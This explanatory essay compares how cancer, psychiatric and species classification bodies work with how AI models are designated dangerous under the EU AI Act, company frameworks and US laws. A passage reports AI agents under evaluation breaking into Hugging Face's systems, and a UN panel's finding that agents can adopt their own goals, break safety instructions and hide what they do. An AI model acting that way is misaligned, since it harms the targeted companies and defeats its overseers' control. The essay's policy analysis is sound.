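# Lessons from scientific classification bodies for deciding which AI systems are dangerous

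## What does a scientific classification body decide?

A scientific classification body is an organisation in which experts sort things into categories according to written criteria. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), sorts substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. The American Psychiatric Association decides which conditions count as mental disorders, and the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts species by how close they are to extinction. Governments, courts, doctors and companies act on these judgments and have argued about them for decades. Governments and AI companies now have a similar job, in which they have far less experience, of deciding which AI systems are dangerous enough to need special rules.

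### Hazard and risk

IARC's categories express how sure its experts are that something can cause cancer. In October 2015 it placed processed meat, which includes bacon, ham and sausages, in its top category, for things that cause cancer in humans. Tobacco smoking is in the same category but is far more harmful. *Processed meat can cause cancer, red meat probably can*, a Country Guide news report from the time, puts cancer deaths worldwide at about 34,000 a year from diets high in processed meat and about one million from tobacco. The experts could have classified processed meat the same way without knowing how many people it kills.

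A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, however unlikely the harm is in practice. Risk is the probability and size of the harm, given how much exposure there is to the hazard. IARC (2019), in the preamble that sets the rules for its evaluations, calls the distinction fundamental. That year, the agency changed "carcinogenic risks" to "carcinogenic hazards" in the official title of its report series, the IARC Monographs.

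IARC assesses hazards on their own because a low exposure may still reach a great many people, and because in many populations nobody knows how high the exposure is. Cogliano, Baan and colleagues (2004) add in *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation* that a chemical sealed inside a factory poses almost no risk until an accident, such as a leaking tank, exposes people to it. The drawback is that the label doesn't show how large the risk is. IARC (2024) accepts that two agents with the same classification may pose very different risks, depending on how people are exposed to them and how strong the effect is at a given dose. Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO* also points out that an agent in a high category is not necessarily more potent than one in a lower category.

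### The three bodies

IARC was founded in 1965, and almost at once people began writing to it for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. In 1971 its Governing Council agreed to produce the Monographs. For each volume, IARC recruits a new working group of scientists, who review the published evidence on a few "agents" (such as a chemical, a virus or an occupation like painting) and place each in one of four groups. By July 2026, according to IARC, working groups had classified 135 agents as carcinogenic to humans, 98 as probably carcinogenic and 329 as possibly carcinogenic, and had judged 498, nearly half the total, not classifiable. National regulators and health agencies use the findings to decide what to control.

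The Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM) belongs to the American Psychiatric Association, a professional society of more than 39,000 physicians. After the Second World War, four rival classifications of mental disorder were in use in the United States, and the Association wanted a single one. The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum recalls in Columbia Medicine's *Columbia and the DSM* that the purpose was "simply to help us know who was in our institutions". The first edition, in 1952, had 106 diagnoses; by 1980 there were nearly 300. For each disorder, the manual now sets out which symptoms a patient must have, for how long, and what the clinician must rule out. Each diagnosis also has a code that providers use for billing, according to the Association's *About DSM*. The manual now matters to insurers, researchers and courts as well as to doctors. The current edition dates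 from 2022, and a committee has since proposed changing "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific", according to the Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026).

IUCN, a union of governments and private organisations, has kept its Red List of threatened species since 1964. Specialists, most of them volunteers, place each species in a category that runs from "least concern" to "extinct", and conservation groups, funders and governments use the list to set priorities. The Red List has no legal force of its own, but many countries keep separate lists that do. Under the US Endangered Species Act of 1973, two federal agencies decide which species are endangered or threatened. Once an animal species is listed as endangered, it is generally illegal to kill or harm its members, and other federal agencies must avoid pushing the species closer to extinction.

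These bodies do not all classify the same thing. IARC's groups concern hazard only. The Red List concerns risk, since a species moves up the scale as its extinction becomes more likely. A DSM diagnosis describes a person's current state rather than a hazard or a risk, and distress or impairment is usually part of the definition.

### From measurement to action

Measuring, classifying, designating and choosing what to do are four steps that are better kept separate, though people often conflate them. The first two are publicly documented for acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics and synthetic fibres. In the measuring step, researchers followed a large group of workers and found more lung cancer deaths among those with higher exposure. Classifying is an expert judgment that places a thing in a category using written criteria. According to IARC, 29 experts from 13 countries met in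 Lyon for eight days in June 2024, weighed the studies of workers alongside animal and laboratory evidence, and put acrylonitrile in the top group.

A designation is a formal decision that triggers duties or restrictions. IARC has no power to make one, but California does. Under Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986, the state keeps a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer". Cogliano and colleagues explain that a chemical can be added to the list because of a finding by IARC or one of a few other recognised bodies. A scientific judgment by IARC can therefore put a chemical on California's legal list before anyone has estimated how many Californians it will harm.

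Choosing what to do about a hazard is a different kind of decision. A government can ban a carcinogen, limit it, label it or leave it alone, and the right choice depends on costs and alternatives that cancer specialists have no special knowledge of. The US National Research Council similarly separated risk assessment, the scientific description of harm, from risk management, the weighing of policies. IARC identifies hazards but leaves others to estimate the risks. It makes no recommendations on regulation, although it does say that finding a cancer hazard "should trigger some action". That action can be slow. Many national guidelines advise people to limit processed meat, but in September 2026, eleven years after IARC classified it, WHO was still developing its own advice on how much to eat, according to WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026).

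| Step | Cancer hazards | Mental disorders | Threatened species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Epidemiologists and laboratory scientists | Researchers, and clinicians who examine patients | Field biologists |
| Classifying | IARC working groups | The American Psychiatric Association writes the categories; clinicians place patients in them | IUCN's assessors, or national agencies and committees |
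| Designating | Regulators, such as California's | Courts, insurers and benefit agencies | Governments, under national law |
| Choosing what to do | Governments, employers and consumers | Clinicians and patients, judges | Governments, landowners and conservation groups |

The American species agencies classify and designate in a single decision. In psychiatry the two are much more separate, though lawyers keep trying to use classifications as legal designations. Rix (2025), in *DSM and ICD classifications in medico-legal reporting*, recounts the English case of Stephen Dowds, who had killed his partner, very probably while drunk. English law can reduce murder to manslaughter when the killer had a "recognised medical condition". Dowds argued on appeal that "acute intoxication" qualified because it appears in the International Classification of Diseases, WHO's counterpart to the DSM. In 2012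 the court disagreed. The judges reasoned that doctors may have good reasons to include drunkenness in a guide for describing patients, but Parliament had given no indication that it meant to let killers rely on it.

### Why people fight over categories

Disputes over classification start when the evidence is incomplete, as it was for talc, which the same Lyon meeting considered in 2024. Many studies had found more ovarian cancer among women who used body powder in the genital area. The experts classified talc as "probably carcinogenic" rather than "carcinogenic" because they thought that asbestos in the talc could have caused the cancers, and that women with cancer might have reported their use of powder differently from women without it. Other experts might well have reached a different classification from the same studies.

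More data can settle a question like that, but not where to divide a continuum. Psychiatric News' *Efforts to Describe Mental Illnesses Continue to Make Progress* (2019) describes how the people revising the DSM ran into a lack of clear boundaries between disorders, and between disorder and normality. Since 1980 the manual has dealt with this largely by counting symptoms. A diagnosis of major depression requires five out of nine. No biological fact makes the threshold five rather than four, and a patient with four symptoms may be just as miserable. The threshold is partly a convention, though that doesn't mean any other would work as well.

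Classifications also have practical consequences. A psychiatric diagnosis can affect someone's treatment, job, criminal sentence or compensation for an injury, as Gordon and Cosgrove (2013) note. These consequences can in turn influence the classification. When some public services required a diagnosis of "autistic disorder" specifically, clinicians were occasionally pressured to give that diagnosis so that a patient would qualify. With carcinogens, the difficulty is that one group pays to reduce exposure and another benefits. I suspect much of the disagreement about categories is really about their consequences.

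### Two ways of being wrong

A classification body can list something harmless (a false positive) or fail to list something harmful (a false negative). With the same evidence, a stricter standard of proof produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, so reducing both requires better evidence.

How strong the evidence should be before a body lists a substance as harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that the substance has probability p of being harmful, that missing a harmful substance causes a loss of M, and that listing a harmless one causes a loss of F. Listing has the lower expected loss when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to list at any probability above 10 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. Real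 bodies do not calculate like this, and the losses are hard to quantify, but any phrase such as "sufficient evidence" implies some trade-off of this kind.

The two errors also harm different people at different times. If IARC wrongly lists a chemical, its manufacturers lose sales quickly and know whom to complain to. If IARC misses a carcinogen, the people it harms may never find out. Cancer often takes 20 years or more to appear, so workers can breathe in a carcinogen for decades before a study of humans detects the danger. In 1998 an IARC group judged the human evidence on acrylonitrile inadequate and classified it as only "possibly carcinogenic", based on animal studies. It took another 26 years for a working group to conclude that it causes lung cancer. In psychiatry, both errors harm the patient, since a wrong diagnosis leads to needless treatment and stigma, and a missed one delays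 help. The difference is starker for species, because a government can later remove a wrongly listed animal from the list, but extinction is permanent.

IARC's *The role of epidemiology in cancer hazard identification* argues that the agency has missed carcinogens more often than it has wrongly listed agents as carcinogenic. When working groups reviewed the more than 100 agents then in the top group, they reaffirmed all but one, a type of human papillomavirus. But in 1983, participants at a workshop in Oxford discussed ten agents that caused cancer in animals but for which the human evidence was unconvincing, and they expected it to remain unconvincing for most of the ten. Over the next 40 years, IARC groups found sufficient human evidence for three of them, including formaldehyde, and limited evidence for another four.

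This is IARC's assessment of its own work, and some epidemiologists have argued that expert judgment of observational studies produces many false positives. The reaffirmations are the weaker part of IARC's case because later groups applied much the same criteria as earlier ones and could have repeated their errors. The Oxford list is more persuasive because new and better studies drove most of the changes, but it does not extend to other fields. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled*, critics of the DSM's fifth edition complained of too many false positives. They included Allen Frances, who had led work on the fourth edition.

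### The same problem with AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could enable severe harm, such as substantially helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Developers and outside testers use tests or trials called capability evaluations to find out whether a model has a given ability. They might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or compare how well novices do a laboratory task with and without the model's help.

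A dangerous capability is a hazard in IARC's sense of the word. The risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it, and how many people would want to misuse it. The four steps apply to AI too. An evaluation is a measurement, and someone must then judge whether the result crosses a threshold, the value or finding at which a thing moves from one category to the next. Duties may follow, for example under the EU's AI Act, and someone has to decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. A single company can end up doing most of this for its own product, as if a chemical manufacturer ran the animal tests, judged the results and decided on the warning label.

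Both errors are possible with AI systems as well. A false positive keeps a useful system from people who would have benefited from it. A miss may be impossible to undo, especially if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download. The cancer, psychiatric and species bodies have worked under this kind of uncertainty for half a century or more, with interested parties watching. Which of their practices should those who designate AI systems copy, adapt or avoid?

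## How is an AI system declared dangerous today?

The European Union has a legal procedure for designating AI models, much as the United States has one for endangered species. Elsewhere, AI companies mostly classify their own models, and the American laws passed so far mainly require them to publish how they do it.

### The European procedure

The EU AI Act's strictest category for general-purpose models is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Roughly, it covers the most capable models, whose abilities or reach could cause harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples of such harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI itself.

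*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train it.

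An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the total as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^25, which is just over the threshold. A developer can make this estimate before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested.

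The presumption's weakness is that computation measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. IARC would not classify a chemical by the size of the plant that makes it. The Act's drafters knew this. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, describes the figure as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with tests of models' abilities.

*Article 52* requires a provider (the Act's word for the company that offers a model) to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays in the category. This puts the burden of proof on the provider, which allows some false positives in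 order to avoid misses.

The Commission can also designate a model that no one has notified, or one below the threshold. For this it uses seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the training data
- the amount of computation used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
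- results on tests of ability, including how autonomously the model works and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end-users

The first five criteria describe the model, so they relate to hazard. The last two describe exposure, which an IARC working group would set aside. The EU's category combines hazard and exposure, so an outsider can't tell from the label alone whether a model was included because it is unusually capable or because it is widely used.

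A provider whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, although it may protect trade secrets. It does not appear to have published one yet, so the public cannot look up which AI models are in the EU's category the way it can look up acrylonitrile in IARC's classifications or a species on the Red List.

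### What follows from designation

All providers of general-purpose models must document certain information and publish a summary of their training data. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds duties for models in the systemic-risk category. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. These duties also apply to openly published models, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

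Designation under the Act imposes these duties but does not itself forbid the provider to sell the model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has been able to demand information, test a model itself and require a provider to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

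The AI Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice, and says it may use its formal powers where these are not enough. The office is small, with 36 staff in its evaluation unit according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), so it leaves much of the measuring to the companies. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including how much computation a company used. The complaint is strong because the presumption depends on the computation figure, and a provider that gets it wrong may never notify anyone.

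### The EU's Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel is the body in the EU system that most resembles an IARC working group. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026. Most of them work in universities. They serve for two years at a time, and the rules bar them from working for AI providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel advises on which models pose systemic risk, helps develop ways to test them, and supports national authorities on request.

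The EU's scientific panel can send the AI Office a formal warning called a "qualified alert". This is its strongest power, as it does not classify anything itself. The panel can issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. *Article 90* of the EU AI Act requires the alert to set out the facts and the reasons. Members can begin work on one at any time without waiting for the Commission to ask.

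Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), an alert needs a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60. The AI Office may then investigate, and the Commission may designate the model, but neither has to. An IARC finding has a more automatic effect under California's Proposition 65.

The panel can also ask for information that a company has not made public. The rapporteur, the member who leads a particular task, makes the request with the support of at least a third of the members (20 people). The AI Office can refuse the request if it finds it unnecessary or disproportionate. Otherwise, the Commission sends it to the company. Only the rapporteur and the members assigned to the same task, normally two, may read the answer.

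This protects trade secrets but weakens the panel's judgment somewhat, because thirty-one people might have to vote on an alert when only three of them have read the main evidence. At IARC, by contrast, everyone in the room can read the published studies. The regulation also provides for paying rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the AI Office requests, but members who prepare an alert on their own initiative seem to go unpaid.

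The panel seems not to have issued an alert so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the meeting of 23 November 2026, mentions none. At that meeting, members were still settling the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, weapons and loss of control. But the panel has had a serious case to consider. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Panel members held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss such incidents, and then contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed.

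The incident also raised doubt about whether the Act applies to models that escape while still in testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act's text supports both readings. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market, which could exclude a model under evaluation. But providers must also assess risks that stem from a model's development, and their duty to notify can start before training is finished. It would be strange if an AI company could claim an exemption because its model was not yet on the market, since a chemical company could not claim one for a leak of a chemical not yet for sale.

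### Companies that judge their own models

The leading developers began classifying their own models long before the AI Office gained its powers. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three work in much the same way. The company picks a few kinds of severe harm, describes the level of ability at which a model could contribute to each, and sets out the safeguards needed at that level. It then tests its models and decides whether they have reached any of these levels.

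The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework classes a model as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. In biology and chemistry, a High model is one that gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because the model might do harm or be stolen before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

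Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its September 2025 framework adds a margin for error with "alert thresholds", test results that a model should reach before the critical level, leaving the company time to prepare. Doctors similarly monitor patients whose blood sugar is high but not yet in the diabetic range.

These thresholds are written in words, whereas the EU's is a number, 10^25 operations used in training. Someone has to decide how much help is "meaningful" and who counts as a novice, just as an IARC working group has to decide when evidence is "sufficient". A threshold that describes help with weapons is closer to what people worry about than a count of operations, but the result depends heavily on who interprets it. Outside testers often take part, although the company that built the model and hopes to sell it makes the final decision.

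Anthropic's approach to biological and chemical weapons risk is the best example to examine in detail because it covers several models. The company uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons. The higher one concerns novel weapons, which could do far more damage.

The lower threshold first had consequences in May 2025, for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. The model's system card, the report a developer publishes on a new model's abilities and safety, describes a trial in which people without specialist expertise drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with only internet access averaged 25 per cent, and those who also had Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would remain acceptable if the model multiplied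 scores by up to 2.8. The result was slightly below this limit, and Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It therefore applied its stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with such weapons and tighter protection of the model's weights.

Anthropic therefore based its classification on how bad it would be to be wrong, rather than on what it had measured. The formula F / (F + M) in the previous section rests on the same reasoning. The decision was easier because a false alarm would do little harm, since Anthropic could still sell the model and most customers never ask about pathogens.

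By September 2026, whether Anthropic's latest model had reached the lower threshold was no longer a close call, and the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached it. The question was now whether a model had crossed the higher threshold. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

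Anthropic acted fairly well in this case, since in 2025 it gave a model a higher classification when its own figures would have allowed a lower one. But the company itself wrote the thresholds, ran or commissioned the tests, interpreted the results and chose the safeguards. An outsider can read the system card and disagree, as Mowshowitz might have done, but cannot change the classification. The company's incentive to choose a lower classification also grows with the stakes, because a model that crosses the higher threshold would be its most capable product and presumably the most expensive to hold back.

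### The United States

American law so far builds on these company frameworks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

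California's law designates companies rather than models, based on their size and how much computation they use, and leaves them to classify the models they build. A company that ignores its own published threshold now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, where previously it risked only embarrassment. The law does not stop a company from setting a lax threshold.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

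At the federal level, AI companies made voluntary commitments when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Auditors could provide some of the outside checking that company frameworks lack, but a company that hires its own auditor keeps some influence over the result.

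Despite its name, the accord does not put any AI system in a special category. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", but the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the legal definition did not change. The term covers everything from a spam filter to Claude Mythos 5.2, so it does not distinguish among AI systems.

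Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to classify dangerous AI systems itself. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026 and not yet law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits listed in the statute. Companies would no longer set the criteria, which would be public and binding. But the list could cover too much, and only another act of Congress could correct it. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover systems people use now. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

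### Bodies that assess but do not designate

Several public bodies measure how dangerous AI systems are, which is one of the four steps, but they cannot put a system in a legal category. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models, often before release and by agreement with the developer. They can tell a company that its safeguards are easy to break, but they cannot forbid the release.

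The International AI Safety Report summarises existing research on what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong. Governments commissioned it after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 100 experts contribute under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Like IARC, it does not recommend policy, but IARC's experts place each agent they review in a group. The safety report does not judge whether any particular model is dangerous, which makes it harder for a regulator to act on and probably easier for governments to agree to.

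The United Nations has a newer body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. It has 40 independent experts, and one of its co-chairs is Bengio, who also sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. Its mandate is to produce assessments that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. In September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

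Bengio said three conditions for losing control of an AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one its developers did not intend), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel thought the most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

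That analysis makes drawing up categories somewhat harder, because two of Bengio's three conditions, the goal and the ability, are largely properties of the model, while the third depends on where someone runs it. The panel also found that the problem for governments is moving from models to agents, but the EU designates models, and the company thresholds mostly describe what a model can do. The same model may be fairly safe in a chat window and much less safe with a network connection and several days to work unattended. IARC can leave such circumstances to whoever estimates the risk, but nobody currently has a clear duty to do the equivalent for AI agents.

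| Arrangement | Who measures | Who classifies | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers; the AI Office can also test models | The Commission, helped by a presumption based on computation; the Scientific Panel can only alert and advise | Developers, who must meet the duties; the AI Office, which can impose fines or have a model withdrawn |
| Company frameworks | Developers and the outside testers they invite | The developer's leadership | The developer |
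| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developers | Developers, under frameworks they must publish | Developers; the states can seek penalties |
| White House accord | Developers, with outside auditors to come | Nobody | Companies, voluntarily |
| Government AI institutes | The institutes' own testers | Nobody | Developers and governments, if they choose |
| International AI Safety Report and UN panel | Other researchers, whose work the experts review | Nobody | Governments, if they choose |

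## How does IARC decide whether something causes cancer?

IARC's working groups review other scientists' studies rather than running experiments. They grade the evidence under written rules, then use a table to turn the grades into a classification. The rules are in the 2019 preamble, so anyone who doubts a classification can retrace most of the steps.

### A year of preparation and eight days in Lyon

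About a year before a working group meets, IARC announces which agents it plans to review. Most come from a priority list that advisers draw up roughly every five years. IARC then asks the public for relevant studies and the names of experts. For the latest meeting, on cannabis smoking in November 2026, the call for experts closed the previous December and the call for data closed on 10 October, according to IARC (2026). IARC keeps experts with conflicts of interest out of the working group and, about two months before the meeting, publishes the names of everyone attending.

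IARC's staff search scientific databases and screen the titles and abstracts. The working group checks that screening, reads the remaining studies in full and records why it leaves any out. Members write first drafts before the group meets, noting each study's strengths and weaknesses. IARC requires someone with no connection to a study to write or review its summary.

The meeting in Lyon lasts about eight days. Members first work in four subgroups, covering exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and mechanisms (how the agent acts in the body). The last three each propose a grade for their evidence. The exposure subgroup gives no grade, but the others need its work because a study of factory workers, for example, is reliable only if it accurately estimates what they breathed in.

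In the second part, the whole working group meets. Each subgroup presents its drafts to members who had no part in writing them, and the full group adopts or changes the proposed grades. The chair then proposes an overall classification. The group aims for consensus, meaning broad agreement rather than unanimity, and the chair may poll the members if consensus is unclear. IARC's staff may contribute to this decision only by explaining the rules.

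IARC publishes a summary two to four weeks after the meeting and aims to publish the full volume after about nine months. It never releases the drafts, because it thinks they would mislead readers about what the group finally agreed. Readers can therefore see which studies the experts used and what they concluded, but not who changed their mind during the week or why.

### Only public evidence counts

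Working groups generally consider only studies that a journal has published or accepted. They may also use other public documents in final form, such as government reports and doctoral theses, if these give enough detail to judge the methods. IARC says the rule makes the process transparent and stops experts from relying on premature results.

The rule has a drawback for products such as pesticides, where companies do much of the testing and do not always publish the results. In *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded*, Boobis, Cohen and colleagues (2016) point out that pesticide makers must by law give regulators safety studies that follow internationally agreed protocols, and that regulators can see all the raw data. Regulators may have evidence that IARC lacks, which is one reason the two disagree about the weedkiller glyphosate.

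IARC makes a limited exception for unpublished studies of regulated products, such as pesticides and medicines. It invites regulators, and companies through them, to make these studies public before the call for data closes. The working group will consider a study only if outsiders can then judge its quality and results for themselves and check whether the company has reported selectively, for example by releasing one favourable study out of five.

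This seems a reasonable compromise. A regulator has less need for a publication rule because it can demand a company's raw data and check them. IARC cannot, so without the rule its experts would sometimes have to trust a manufacturer's summary. A company that thinks IARC has overlooked good evidence can publish it.

### Three streams of evidence

IARC grades three kinds of evidence, which it calls "streams". The human stream consists mainly of studies that compare cancer rates among people with different exposures. The evidence is "sufficient" if the experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Bias is a flaw in how researchers chose people or collected data, and confounding occurs when something else that accompanies the exposure causes the cancers. If a causal explanation is credible but the experts can't rule out all three, the evidence is "limited". In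 the talc studies, they could not rule out bias in how women reported their powder use or confounding by asbestos.

"Inadequate" human evidence may mean that the studies are poor, that they conflict, or that nobody has done any. A separate grade, "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity", requires several high-quality studies that cover the full range of human exposure and consistently find no link to cancer. Even then, according to IARC, a very small risk remains possible.

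Evidence from animal studies has the same four grades. It is normally "sufficient" if the agent caused more malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-run study can be enough if both sexes developed the tumours. Evidence is "limited" if it comes from one weaker experiment or shows only benign tumours.

The experts rate mechanistic evidence as strong, limited or inadequate. Much of it concerns ten "key characteristics" that researchers found among agents already known to cause cancer in humans, such as damaging DNA, suppressing the immune system or causing chronic inflammation. When the evidence is strong, the experts also record whether it comes from exposed people, human cells and tissues, or other laboratory systems. Mechanistic evidence has become more important because many chemicals have never been studied in people or over an animal's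 lifetime.

The mechanistic stream also has the least precise grades. *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2022) objects that the key characteristics also play a part in other diseases, and that nobody has settled how many of them an agent must show before it counts as a likely carcinogen. IARC partly accepts the first point. Its rules advise caution when oxidative stress is the only characteristic present, because harmless agents can cause it too. The second point matters because strong mechanistic evidence alone can put an agent in Group 2B.

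### How the grades become a group

The working group combines the grades as follows.

| Cancer in humans | Cancer in animals | Mechanisms | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Any grade | Any grade | 1 (carcinogenic) |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | 1 |
| Limited | Sufficient | Any other grade | 2A (probably carcinogenic) |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2A |
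| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | 2A |
| Limited or inadequate | Any grade | Strong evidence that the agent belongs to a class with known or probable carcinogens | 2A |
| Limited | Less than sufficient | Limited or inadequate | 2B (possibly carcinogenic) |
| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong in other laboratory systems only, limited or inadequate | 2B |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong | 2B |
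| All other combinations | | | 3 (not classifiable) |

When the human evidence is not sufficient, IARC classifies an agent mostly by how many of three findings it has: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. One finding generally puts the agent in Group 2B, and two put it in Group 2A as long as at least one comes from people or from human cells or tissues.

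In June 2026 a working group applied the table to three phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible, and put all three in Group 2B. IARC reports that all three had inadequate human evidence and strong mechanistic evidence. The animal evidence was sufficient for two of them and limited for the third, dibutyl phthalate. For the first two, the 2B classification implies that the strong mechanistic evidence came from laboratory systems other than human cells, because the same finding would have put them in Group 2A if it came from human cells and in Group 1 if it came from exposed people.

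The Jerusalem Post's *Smoking weed is 'probably carcinogenic' to humans, WHO research agency says* reports that 20 experts from 10 countries placed cannabis smoking in Group 2A and found limited evidence that it causes testicular cancer. That evidence alone would have led only to the lower Group 2B. The additional evidence for 2A was probably mechanistic, since Dunya News' *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (2026) mentions evidence linking the smoke to biological changes related to cancer.

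Sometimes an agent causes tumours in animals by a process that does not happen in people. Boobis and colleagues cite certain kidney tumours in male rats as an example. When there is strong evidence that tumours arose this way, the working group disregards them and asks whether the remaining tumours still amount to sufficient evidence. In exceptional cases, it may also choose a different group from the one in the table, but it must explain why.

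The groups describe how strong the evidence is that an agent causes cancer, not its potency (how much cancer a given dose causes). IARC states that "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning, so Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic") does not mean that an agent is more than 50 per cent likely to be carcinogenic.

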